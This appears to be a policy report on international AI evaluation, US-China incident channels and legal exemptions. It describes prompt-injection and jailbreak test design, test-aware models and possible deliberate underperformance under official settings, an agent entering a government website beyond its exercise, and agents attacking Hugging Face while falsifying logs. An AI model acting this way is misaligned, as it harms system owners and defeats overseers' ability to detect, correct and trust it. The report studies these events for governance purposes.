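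In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably violating the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Many American seismologists attributed the apparent violations to errors in how the US calibrated its estimates of explosion size from distant seismic readings. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, close to the source, and compare the result with the distant seismic reading. The treaty took effect in 1990, because the two governments took much longer to agree on how to measure compliance than to agree on the limit.

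Earthquakes gave these seismologists constant practice on signals that nobody considered secret. AI laboratories can practise testing in the same way on openly published models.

### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes, which test advanced models, have begun to practise testing together through an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, so its testing contacts with the members take place outside the network.

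At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* says the network's mandate changed along with its name. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

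The new name drops the word "safety", as the American institute had done six months earlier. The narrower purpose may help keep the United States involved, since a government that rejects international regulation can still want accurate measurements. It also suits the division of labour that made the seismologists useful, in which experts measure and governments decide what to permit. The risk is that nobody decides what to permit, since members can agree on how to calculate a model's score without discussing which score would be too dangerous.

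### Three joint exercises

The network has published the results of three joint tests, all aimed mainly at improving methods rather than at judging particular models:

| Published | What the institutes tested | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Academic knowledge, invented answers and multilingual ability | Llama 3.1 405B | Several |
| February 2025 | Responses to harmful requests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 |
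| July 2025 | Behaviour of AI agents, and their hacking ability | Six unnamed models, two of them used only as judges | 9, for the tests of behaviour |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the 2024 exercise as a pilot on a model from Meta. They learned that small differences in method and the techniques engineers use to make a large model cheaper to run could both change the results considerably.

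Singapore led the multilingual exercise of February 2025, although *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also credits Japan and Britain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated them, in some languages only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A separate model and people who knew the language then both judged whether each answer was acceptable.

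On average, the human judges accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

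The automated judge disagreed with human judges on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the automated judge accepted it because of the warning. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. Only the automated judge rated this answer acceptable.

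The exercise on agents was the largest so far. Singapore led its first strand, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The testers gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email program that sent nothing. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could do harm by being careless. For example, one agent had to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

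The agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. These rates are far below those in the multilingual exercise, which suggests that models are less safe when they act than when they only talk. However, the size of the drop means little because both the models and the tasks had changed. The two automated judges disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and were more lenient in most languages.

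Britain led the second strand, which tested whether agents could solve hacking problems. British, Australian and EU testers first ran the same two sets of problems with the same settings, to check that their equipment was consistent. Each laboratory then varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined Australia and the EU in reading the records of the agents' actions.

The reports name no American participants in the 2025 exercises, although the United States had helped to lead the pilot. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each institute did in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging answers to designing tasks on fraud, but no record shows it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran the hacking tests without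 having designed them.

Dividing the work makes sense in a scientific project, where repeating everything ten times would waste money. It is a bigger problem when the results are to support an accusation or a trade restriction, because a country that has only translated the questions cannot check the answer for itself. Adan and colleagues argue that independent testing requires the ability to run and repeat a test, publish the findings freely and sustain the work over time. Nuclear inspectors addressed the same problem of checking results by sending samples to at least two qualified laboratories.

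### Why the same test gives different scores

Two laboratories can download the same model and the same test questions and still report different results, for reasons ranging from chance to disagreement about what counts as safe.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In the hacking tests, one model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. A laboratory that used a high temperature would therefore have reported a wider gap between the two models.

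The number of attempts can matter far more, depending on how testers count. Suppose that an agent solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. If a laboratory allows n independent attempts and counts any success, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

The agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time when given one attempt and 65 per cent of the time when given ten. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how reliable the agent is, and the second measures how useful it could be to a criminal who keeps trying.

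A limit on how much text an agent may process can also hide its ability, because the agent may reach the limit before it finishes. In the hacking tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no further successes. UK AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models or other problems.

Faulty test equipment can make a model look safer than it is. The agents worked inside simulated computers, and errors in these affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. If an agent solved 50 out of 100 tasks and errors affected 40 per cent of its failures, or 20 tasks, a laboratory whose simulated computers had no such errors could report a score anywhere from 50 to 70 for the same agent.

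Scoring introduces a larger uncertainty. If people pass an agent on 40 per cent of tasks and an automated judge disagrees with them on 23 per cent of the tasks, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 17 to 63 per cent. It would be 63 per cent if every disagreement were a failure the judge missed, and 17 per cent if every disagreement were a safe action it marked as unsafe. The judges in the agent exercise were mostly too lenient, so a laboratory that relied on one would probably have overstated how safe the models were.

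Human scorers sometimes disagree with one another, and translation can change what a prompt tests. Canadian testers translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer tested what their writers intended, because a request can be illegal in one place and harmless in the other. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which readers might find impolite, so a scorer who looked for an explicit "no" would miss some refusals. However, when the institutes compared answers in English with those in other languages, they attributed over 80 per cent of the differences in judgement to differences in what the model had written.

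Even with identical methods, the results of a small test can vary by chance. The agent exercise had 158 tasks on fraud and leaks in each language. If these were a random sample of the situations that matter, the margin of error around a score of 40 per cent would be about 8 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 2,300 tasks, many of which people would have to check.

### What a treaty or standard would have to settle

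The network has started to deal with these problems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in 2026, as they completed their first joint guidance. The guidance covers how outside testers should define what they want to measure, choose suitable questions, record their settings and scoring rules, and keep logs. It complements the American guidance on benchmarks described in the previous section. It is advisory, so two laboratories can both follow it and still make different choices.

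A rule with a penalty would need a narrower specification. It would have to identify the exact version of the model and the software that runs it, and fix the number of attempts, the limits on text and time, the tools and the scoring criteria. People would have to check a sample of the automated judgements in every language. The rule would also have to specify the margin of error it allows, and whether a model fails when its score is above the limit or only when the whole margin around that score is above it. With a limit of 40 per cent and a margin of 8 points, a model that scores 47 would fail under the first test but pass under the second.

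Identical settings would not always be fair, because models respond differently to them. UK AISI therefore recommends that testers first try out settings on a few tasks for each model. If a test did not allow this, a developer could exploit it by building a model that performs poorly under the official settings and well under others. It would probably be better to standardise the procedure and budget for finding the best settings than to standardise the settings themselves. Laboratories would then differ somewhat in how skilfully they searched, so the allowed margin would have to cover that as well.

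States could measure such differences as nuclear laboratories do, by sending several institutes the same unlabelled samples. Here the samples would be AI models, some of them altered to have a known weakness. The spread of the results would show how much disagreement to expect between honest laboratories. Repeating the test over several years could produce the equivalent of the IAEA's target values. An institute that missed a planted weakness would know it had to improve before anyone relied on its findings.

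Secrecy makes joint testing harder. Developers can train models to pass a test if its questions are published, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. But other countries cannot repeat a test without seeing the questions. In an essay published alongside the network's guidance, Canada's institute proposes that testers be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive data and successful ways around safeguards. This would work between allies, but a country facing a penalty would probably want to see the questions, perhaps through the kind of secure computer that researchers have proposed for treaty verification.

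Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the United Nations panel warned that leading systems are increasingly able to do this and give misleading results. The simulated tools in the agent exercise may have made the test easier to recognise. Nuclear inspectors have to guard against governments that deceive them, but the uranium itself does not change when it is inspected. Until researchers can reliably detect when a model is behaving differently because of a test, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. An agent that sends money to a stranger in a test has shown that it can do so, but a refusal may only mean that the agent recognised the test.

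For these reasons, a treaty could not yet safely use a single score to judge whether a state had complied. To produce evidence, it could more reasonably require developers to allow agreed tests, and require at least two institutes to run those tests and publish their methods and margins of error.

### Research that rivals could share

Joint exercises improve existing tests, but several methods that a treaty would need do not exist yet. Some American and Chinese scientists want to develop those methods together, and two publications in 2025 tried to identify where joint work would be safe.

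*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers from rival states already work together on AI, and that the danger depends on the subject. It considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example through access to the other's systems. It concludes that two areas may be suitable: mechanisms for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling risks.

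The same concerns apply very differently to other topics:

| Research topic | Could it make models more capable? | Could it reveal secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| How to report statistical error in tests | Hardly | Hardly |
| Tamper-evident devices for checking data centres | Hardly | Yes, if it exposes weaknesses in a country's chips |
| Tests of help with biological weapons | Not directly | Yes, through the questions and correct answers |
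| Methods for reading a model's inner workings | Possibly, by showing how to improve it | Only if partners study unpublished models |
| Training models to follow instructions | Yes | Yes, if companies share their own techniques |

Verification is also a promising subject for joint research because neither side would trust a device that the other had designed alone. If American and Soviet engineers had worked together to find flaws in the INF Treaty's X-ray machine, they might have settled their dispute over it before inspectors needed it. A company or government would need to keep its best models and newest chips out of the project, but researchers could use published models and older hardware instead.

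The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, came out of an April meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of leading American companies and scientists from Chinese universities. The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. It also points out that competitors share an interest in some results, such as verification methods and ways of evaluating risk, because such results give little commercial advantage and an accident would hurt all of them.

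The agreed list sets out research questions but comes with no money or staff. Funding agencies in different countries can still use it to support compatible work without a treaty. The hard part of a joint project is deciding who may use which model, who owns the results and what happens if one side finds a serious weakness.

Scientists have also tried to agree on what AI should never do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in Beijing. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they proposed red lines, which the Future of Life Institute lists as autonomous replication or self-improvement, seeking power, assisting weapon development, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. The group called for research on how countries could verify safety claims at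 its Venice meeting that September, and met in Shanghai in July 2025.

The red lines show that some prominent scientists in both countries fear similar outcomes, which is evidence against the idea that only one side takes these risks seriously. The red lines are not yet measurable, because almost any advanced model can help with some cyberattack or mislead a user. A rule would need to specify how much help is prohibited, to whom and under what conditions. The participants also attend by choice and speak only for themselves, whereas governments appointed the seismologists of 1976, whose findings went straight to the conference that later negotiated the ban.

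Unofficial work can still influence governments if it produces data. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists could record signals that their own government had never been able to measure on Soviet territory. This weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring at home, and in 1988 the governments ran their joint experiment. In a similar project on AI, Chinese and American laboratories might separately test the same published model and explain every difference between their scores.

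### Whether safety research gives too much away

Sceptics of cooperation object that a government that helps a rival make AI safer also helps it make AI more useful, because safety research is not separate from ordinary AI research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, was developed partly to make systems do what their users want, and it helped turn unreliable text generators into commercial chatbots. A better method of controlling agents would make companies more willing to give them important work, including military work.

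The other part of the objection is that joint work could reveal secrets. To study why a model fails, researchers may have to discuss how its developer trained it. A list of successful attacks on one country's models could help its rival's hackers. Visiting scientists might also pass on what they learn because their government requires it, even if they hadn't intended to.

Supporters can answer much of this by choosing the subject carefully. A shared method for calculating a margin of error doesn't tell anyone how to train a better model. Where researchers would publish their findings anyway, and export controls allow it, a rival could learn most of what formal cooperation offers by reading the published work. Cooperation then mainly adds the chance to ask questions and repeat experiments, which also makes the results credible to both governments.

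States have sometimes wanted a rival to have safety technology. In 1962 American officials publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Such locks would not have made Soviet weapons more powerful, and an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States. The officials could also explain the idea without sharing the design. A simple AI safeguard might spread the same way, but one that requires close work on a company's newest model would not.

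The reply is weaker where a safety method also makes a system more useful. If an improved technique lets a rival's army trust its autonomous drones, it reduces the risk of accidents but also gives the rival an advantage. Governments would have to judge which effect is larger, and a country that believes it is ahead will usually be more cautious than one that is behind. Verification research avoids most of this difficulty because it produces ways to check the other side, but it is useful only if governments eventually want a limit to verify. Chatham House believes that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to secret model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by international agreement. The seismologists kept working under similar conditions because their governments were willing to fund research on monitoring a ban that they were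 not yet prepared to negotiate.

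## Warning other states of AI incidents

Joint tests can catch some dangerous behaviour before a developer releases a model, but other failures will happen during training or use and may affect another country. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its computers has to decide whether it is facing an accident, a crime or an attack. The developer may know the answer, and its government could pass it on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such messages.

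### From detection to reply

A warning has to go through five steps:

1. The company notices that its model has done something it should not have, and works out whose systems it affected.
2. The company reports the incident to its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other state.
4. They send a message over a secure link to someone on duty at the other end.
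5. The other government confirms receipt, checks its systems and asks questions.

A link that delivers a message in a second is of little use if the company took two months to notice the problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff.

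The threshold for warning another state is hard to choose. Suppose American AI agents get into 50 Chinese computer systems in a year without permission, and two of these belong to hospitals, though nothing stops working. If the threshold is any unauthorised access, Washington sends about one warning a week, and Chinese officials may stop reading them closely. If it is physical harm, Washington sends none, and Beijing may discover the hospital intrusions on its own. A threshold based on the type of target, such as hospitals, would produce two warnings.

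Experts have suggested different thresholds for warnings. Triolo expects warnings when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects warnings to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says that both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

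### What earlier agreements required

The 1963 hotline agreement gave Washington and Moscow a secure link but did not require either government to send messages over it. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American staff had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments then agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter, with a radio link in reserve. They chose text over speech because translators could check it. Each side had to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

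The hotline worked well when leaders wanted to use it. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose.

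A later agreement has required the two countries since 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could start a nuclear war. That threshold is narrow enough for both sides to recognise when an incident meets it.

The agreement on incidents at sea, which the American and Soviet navies negotiated in 1972, regulated behaviour as well as communication. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing one another, sometimes risking collision. The agreement required commanders to signal their manoeuvres, keep clear of the other side's formations and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. The navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and review them at annual meetings.

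Serious incidents became rarer after the agreement. Relations were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not be the only cause, but its annual reviews let officers settle complaints without involving their foreign ministries. The agreement applied only to the high seas, and when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, Moscow said that the Americans had entered its territorial waters.

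The United States and China have a weaker arrangement, a 1998 maritime agreement that mainly provides for consultation. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The military channel was therefore closed for 20 months when relations were at their most tense. It is now working again. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported a meeting in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

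The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the closest model for a duty to warn about civilian technology. After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. States adopted the convention that September. If an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety, the government must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep those states informed. Each party names a contact point that is available around the clock.

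The convention has made warnings routine, but the information still depends on the state that had the accident. In March 2011 Japan notified the IAEA of the accident at its Fukushima plant on the first day. But the agency could pass on only what Japan told it, and other governments complained that details came slowly. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe measured traces of radioactive ruthenium that most studies attribute to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its plant there was the source and sent no warning. The convention may not have required one, since the amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health.

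A state that receives no warning of an intrusion by an AI agent is in a worse position than Sweden was, because the intrusion may leave few traces, and these may not show which country it came from or whether anyone ordered it. Anyone with a detector can pick up radiation, and Swedish technicians could tell from the mixture of particles that a reactor had failed, and from the wind roughly where.

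### How Washington and Beijing came to agree

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The follow-up meeting in Geneva in 2024 disappointed the Americans. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

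The leaders issued their statement on nuclear weapons that November, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed officials in both capitals. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two sides agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

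China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Bessent led the two countries' first exchange on AI during the September trade negotiations (每日经济新闻, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Bessent said on 21 September that the two sides had already agreed to a hotline or "incident line" (凤凰网, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit a few days later.

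In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would have a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

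### What both governments confirm

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts of both governments. They agree on the main points, although the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, wherever the Chinese text has "AI". Claims made since then rest mostly on American officials:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
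|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A channel for incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Date of the next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | Not in the public summary of the September agreement |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump says he and Xi agreed to them | Not in the summary of the Shenzhen meeting |
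| Humans always involved in military decisions using AI | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military |

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added little in writing. In the Global Times account, Xi spoke about AI safety but did not mention the channel. The next day in Washington, Trump announced the joint guardrails. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody explained what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent's statement about military decisions did not appear in any text from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

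The two governments have met for this dialogue once for certain, in September. Both governments' texts refer to a "next exchange", which implies that they count that meeting as the first. A second was due in November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade negotiations. No other account supports that date. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) had described the exchange only as set for November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened, and neither had published a threshold or named the people who would staff the channel.

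Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It would be their fourth meeting this year. The summit would be an obvious occasion to announce how their AI safety channel will work, but neither government seems to have promised that. Trump also said in September that he didn't want to "open it up" to China while the United States was ahead.

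### The Australian Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a company can take to detect an AI incident and report it to a government. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with data on the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to records about individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

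Slow detection was the first failure and probably the largest. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the incident, depending on the exact date in August. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, which it did directly, so no intergovernmental channel was involved.

A reporting deadline normally starts when the company learns of an incident, so it can shorten only the second delay:

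| Deadline after discovery | Latest notice if OpenAI discovered it on 1 August | Latest notice if OpenAI discovered it on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August, day 45 | 1 September, day 75 |
| 72 hours | 4 August, day 47 | 3 September, day 77 |
| 15 days | 16 August, day 59 | 15 September, day 89 |

With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard at least a week earlier than it did. A 15-day deadline might have changed nothing, since OpenAI would have met it if the company discovered the access on or after 26 August. Even under the strictest deadline, Australia would have gone more than six weeks without being told.

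A rule about detection would have helped more. If a rule had required OpenAI to review its agents' outside connections within seven days of an exercise, and to report within another 72 hours, Australia would have heard by about 28 June. Such a rule has drawbacks, because a company may run a very large number of agents, and software that reviews their records will miss some intrusions and raise false alarms. But the developer is better placed than any government to do the review, since it knows which agents it was running and what they were supposed to do.

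The case would have been more dangerous between rival states. Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and its technicians had found the intruder on 19 June. They would have had more than six weeks to blame an American intelligence agency, and an American official who answered a call from the Chinese government would truthfully have denied knowing anything. Once OpenAI found out, it might have hesitated to contact a Chinese ministry directly, so the warning would have depended on the US government.

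### Rules that could feed the channel

Several laws and codes already require companies to report incidents, but their authors did not write them for foreign warnings.

| Rule | Main deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's act on frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | State emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
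| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | Cyberspace regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police |

California's definition would probably not have covered the Medicare case. It mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a foreign government's website without hurting anyone may meet none of these conditions. The EU code also focuses on serious harm and breaches of the model's own security.

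China's rules require faster reporting, but they focus on damage to networks and data, so they suit the operator of a hacked system better than the developer of a model that hacked someone else. A Chinese AI company whose agent entered an American hospital's computers might not think it was responsible for reporting the incident.

Reports may also fail to reach the federal government, which controls the incident channel. California's office may pass them on but does not have to. A federal reporting duty would fill that gap if it covered incidents abroad, set a short deadline and named the office that decides whether to warn another state. China could add a similar duty to its cybersecurity rules.

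National rules can differ on many points as long as the messages they produce are compatible. A shared format would make the same few facts available to both sides in the same order. Even the time can cause confusion, because 11 p.m. on 18 June in San Francisco is already 2 p.m. on 19 June in Beijing. An investigator who searches the wrong day's records finds nothing and may conclude that the warning was false. A first message could be short:

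- when the activity started and stopped, in universal time;
- which foreign systems it reached, as far as the sender knows;
- whether it has ended;
- whether anyone in the sender's country ordered it;
- whether the company still holds any data from those systems;
- whom to contact for technical questions.

The nuclear field offers a precedent. The IAEA gives governments standard forms for reporting an emergency, and countries rate nuclear events on a common scale from 0 to 7, so an official can judge how serious an event is before reading the technical details. For AI, the OECD proposed a common reporting framework in February 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It is meant to collect comparable information about incidents, but a government could adapt it for urgent messages. A severity scale would take longer to agree on because, while nuclear experts can estimate radiation doses,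 AI specialists have no common unit for measuring how serious it is when an agent enters a ministry's computers but takes nothing.

A standards committee could write the message format before leaders agree on a threshold. Both countries already have experts on the ISO subcommittee for AI, and the format contains nothing secret. This would be one of the easier ways to connect technical standards with security policy.

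### Whether a warning gives too much away

A warning can embarrass the government that sends it and help its rival. It discloses that a company lost control of its model, may reveal that an unreleased model has strong hacking skills, and shows the other state that its defences failed. The companies have similar reasons to stay silent. A Chinese official might want to withhold the insight that former American officials hoped to gain from the talks, and an American official might want to withhold the same kind of insight from China.

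Silence is also risky, because the other state may discover the intrusion and treat it as deliberate. The trade-off can be written as a simple comparison. A warning is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance that the other state discovers the incident and treats it as an attack if it gets no warning, p₁ is the same chance after a warning, L is the damage such a mistake would cause and C is the cost of what the warning reveals. Suppose that L is 1,000 and C is 20. If a warning reduces the chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, its benefit is 40, and sending it makes sense. If the other side hardly believes it and the chance falls only to 4 per cent, the benefit is 10, and a government would do better to keep quiet.

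Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the other side would believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was an accident. A warning is more convincing if it comes before anyone has noticed the incident, since an attacker would be unlikely to reveal its own operation. It also helps if the sender stops the agent, answers questions and lets the other side check some of the details against its own records. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who supports a hotline, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

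The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, shows that a developer may not know at first that its own agents caused an incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Falsified records might mislead the developer's own government as well as the foreign government it warns, so a first warning should separate what the company has verified from what it assumes.

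The fear of revealing weakness justifies keeping warnings short more than it justifies withholding them. A first warning doesn't need to name the model or explain how it got in, and it could leave out anything that would help others repeat the intrusion. The recipient needs enough information to find the affected system and avoid retaliating by mistake. Triolo thinks that such a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

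An incident channel requires less trust than a limit on training. The ruthenium case suggests that governments will warn each other about embarrassing accidents but stay silent about the most revealing ones. A channel that carries only some warnings could still prevent a crisis, whereas an arms control agreement gives a state little security if the other side obeys it only when convenient.

Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Chatham House expects durable AI governance to emerge mainly in response to a crisis. The hotline and the nuclear accident convention fit that pattern, since governments agreed to each within a year of a disaster or near-disaster.

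Washington and Beijing could start by practising warnings on incidents that are already public. American and Soviet operators tested the hotline around the clock with harmless texts, so they knew it worked before they needed it. AI officials could run a similar drill using the Medicare case. One side would write the warning Australia should have received in June, and the other would say whether it could have found the intrusion from that message alone.

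## Gaps between military, commercial and research rules

The OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare website during an internal exercise, a stage of development that many AI rules only partly cover. Military use is the other large exemption. The same frontier model can therefore be subject to strict rules in a hospital, lighter ones in its developer's laboratory and no AI-specific international rules in an army headquarters.

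### What the exemptions cover

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the amended text in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. Because of the word "exclusively", a translation system sold to both armies and airlines must comply with the Act, though an army's own use of it is exempt.

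Legislators explained this choice in the Act's preamble (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and legislators considered public international law a better framework for military activity. That law governs attacks but contains no standards for testing the software that helps plan them.

National security is also hard to separate from ordinary public security, as an article on Verfassungsblog, a German legal site, points out. The Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. An intelligence service that used the same cameras only for national security would be outside the Act.

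Two further exemptions concern research. One covers systems and models that their makers develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. These exemptions let scientists experiment without completing the paperwork for a finished product.

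They fit AI agents badly, because an agent can do harm outside the laboratory before anyone has released it. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run by its developer to gather data. An agent that strays from a closed exercise into a government website hardly fits that definition. If the Medicare website had been European, OpenAI might still have had duties under hacking laws or the code of practice for general-purpose models, but it could have argued that the exercise itself was exempt.

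The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its exemptions resemble the EU's but differ in strength, as the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) shows:

- Defence is entirely outside: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."
- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
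- Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

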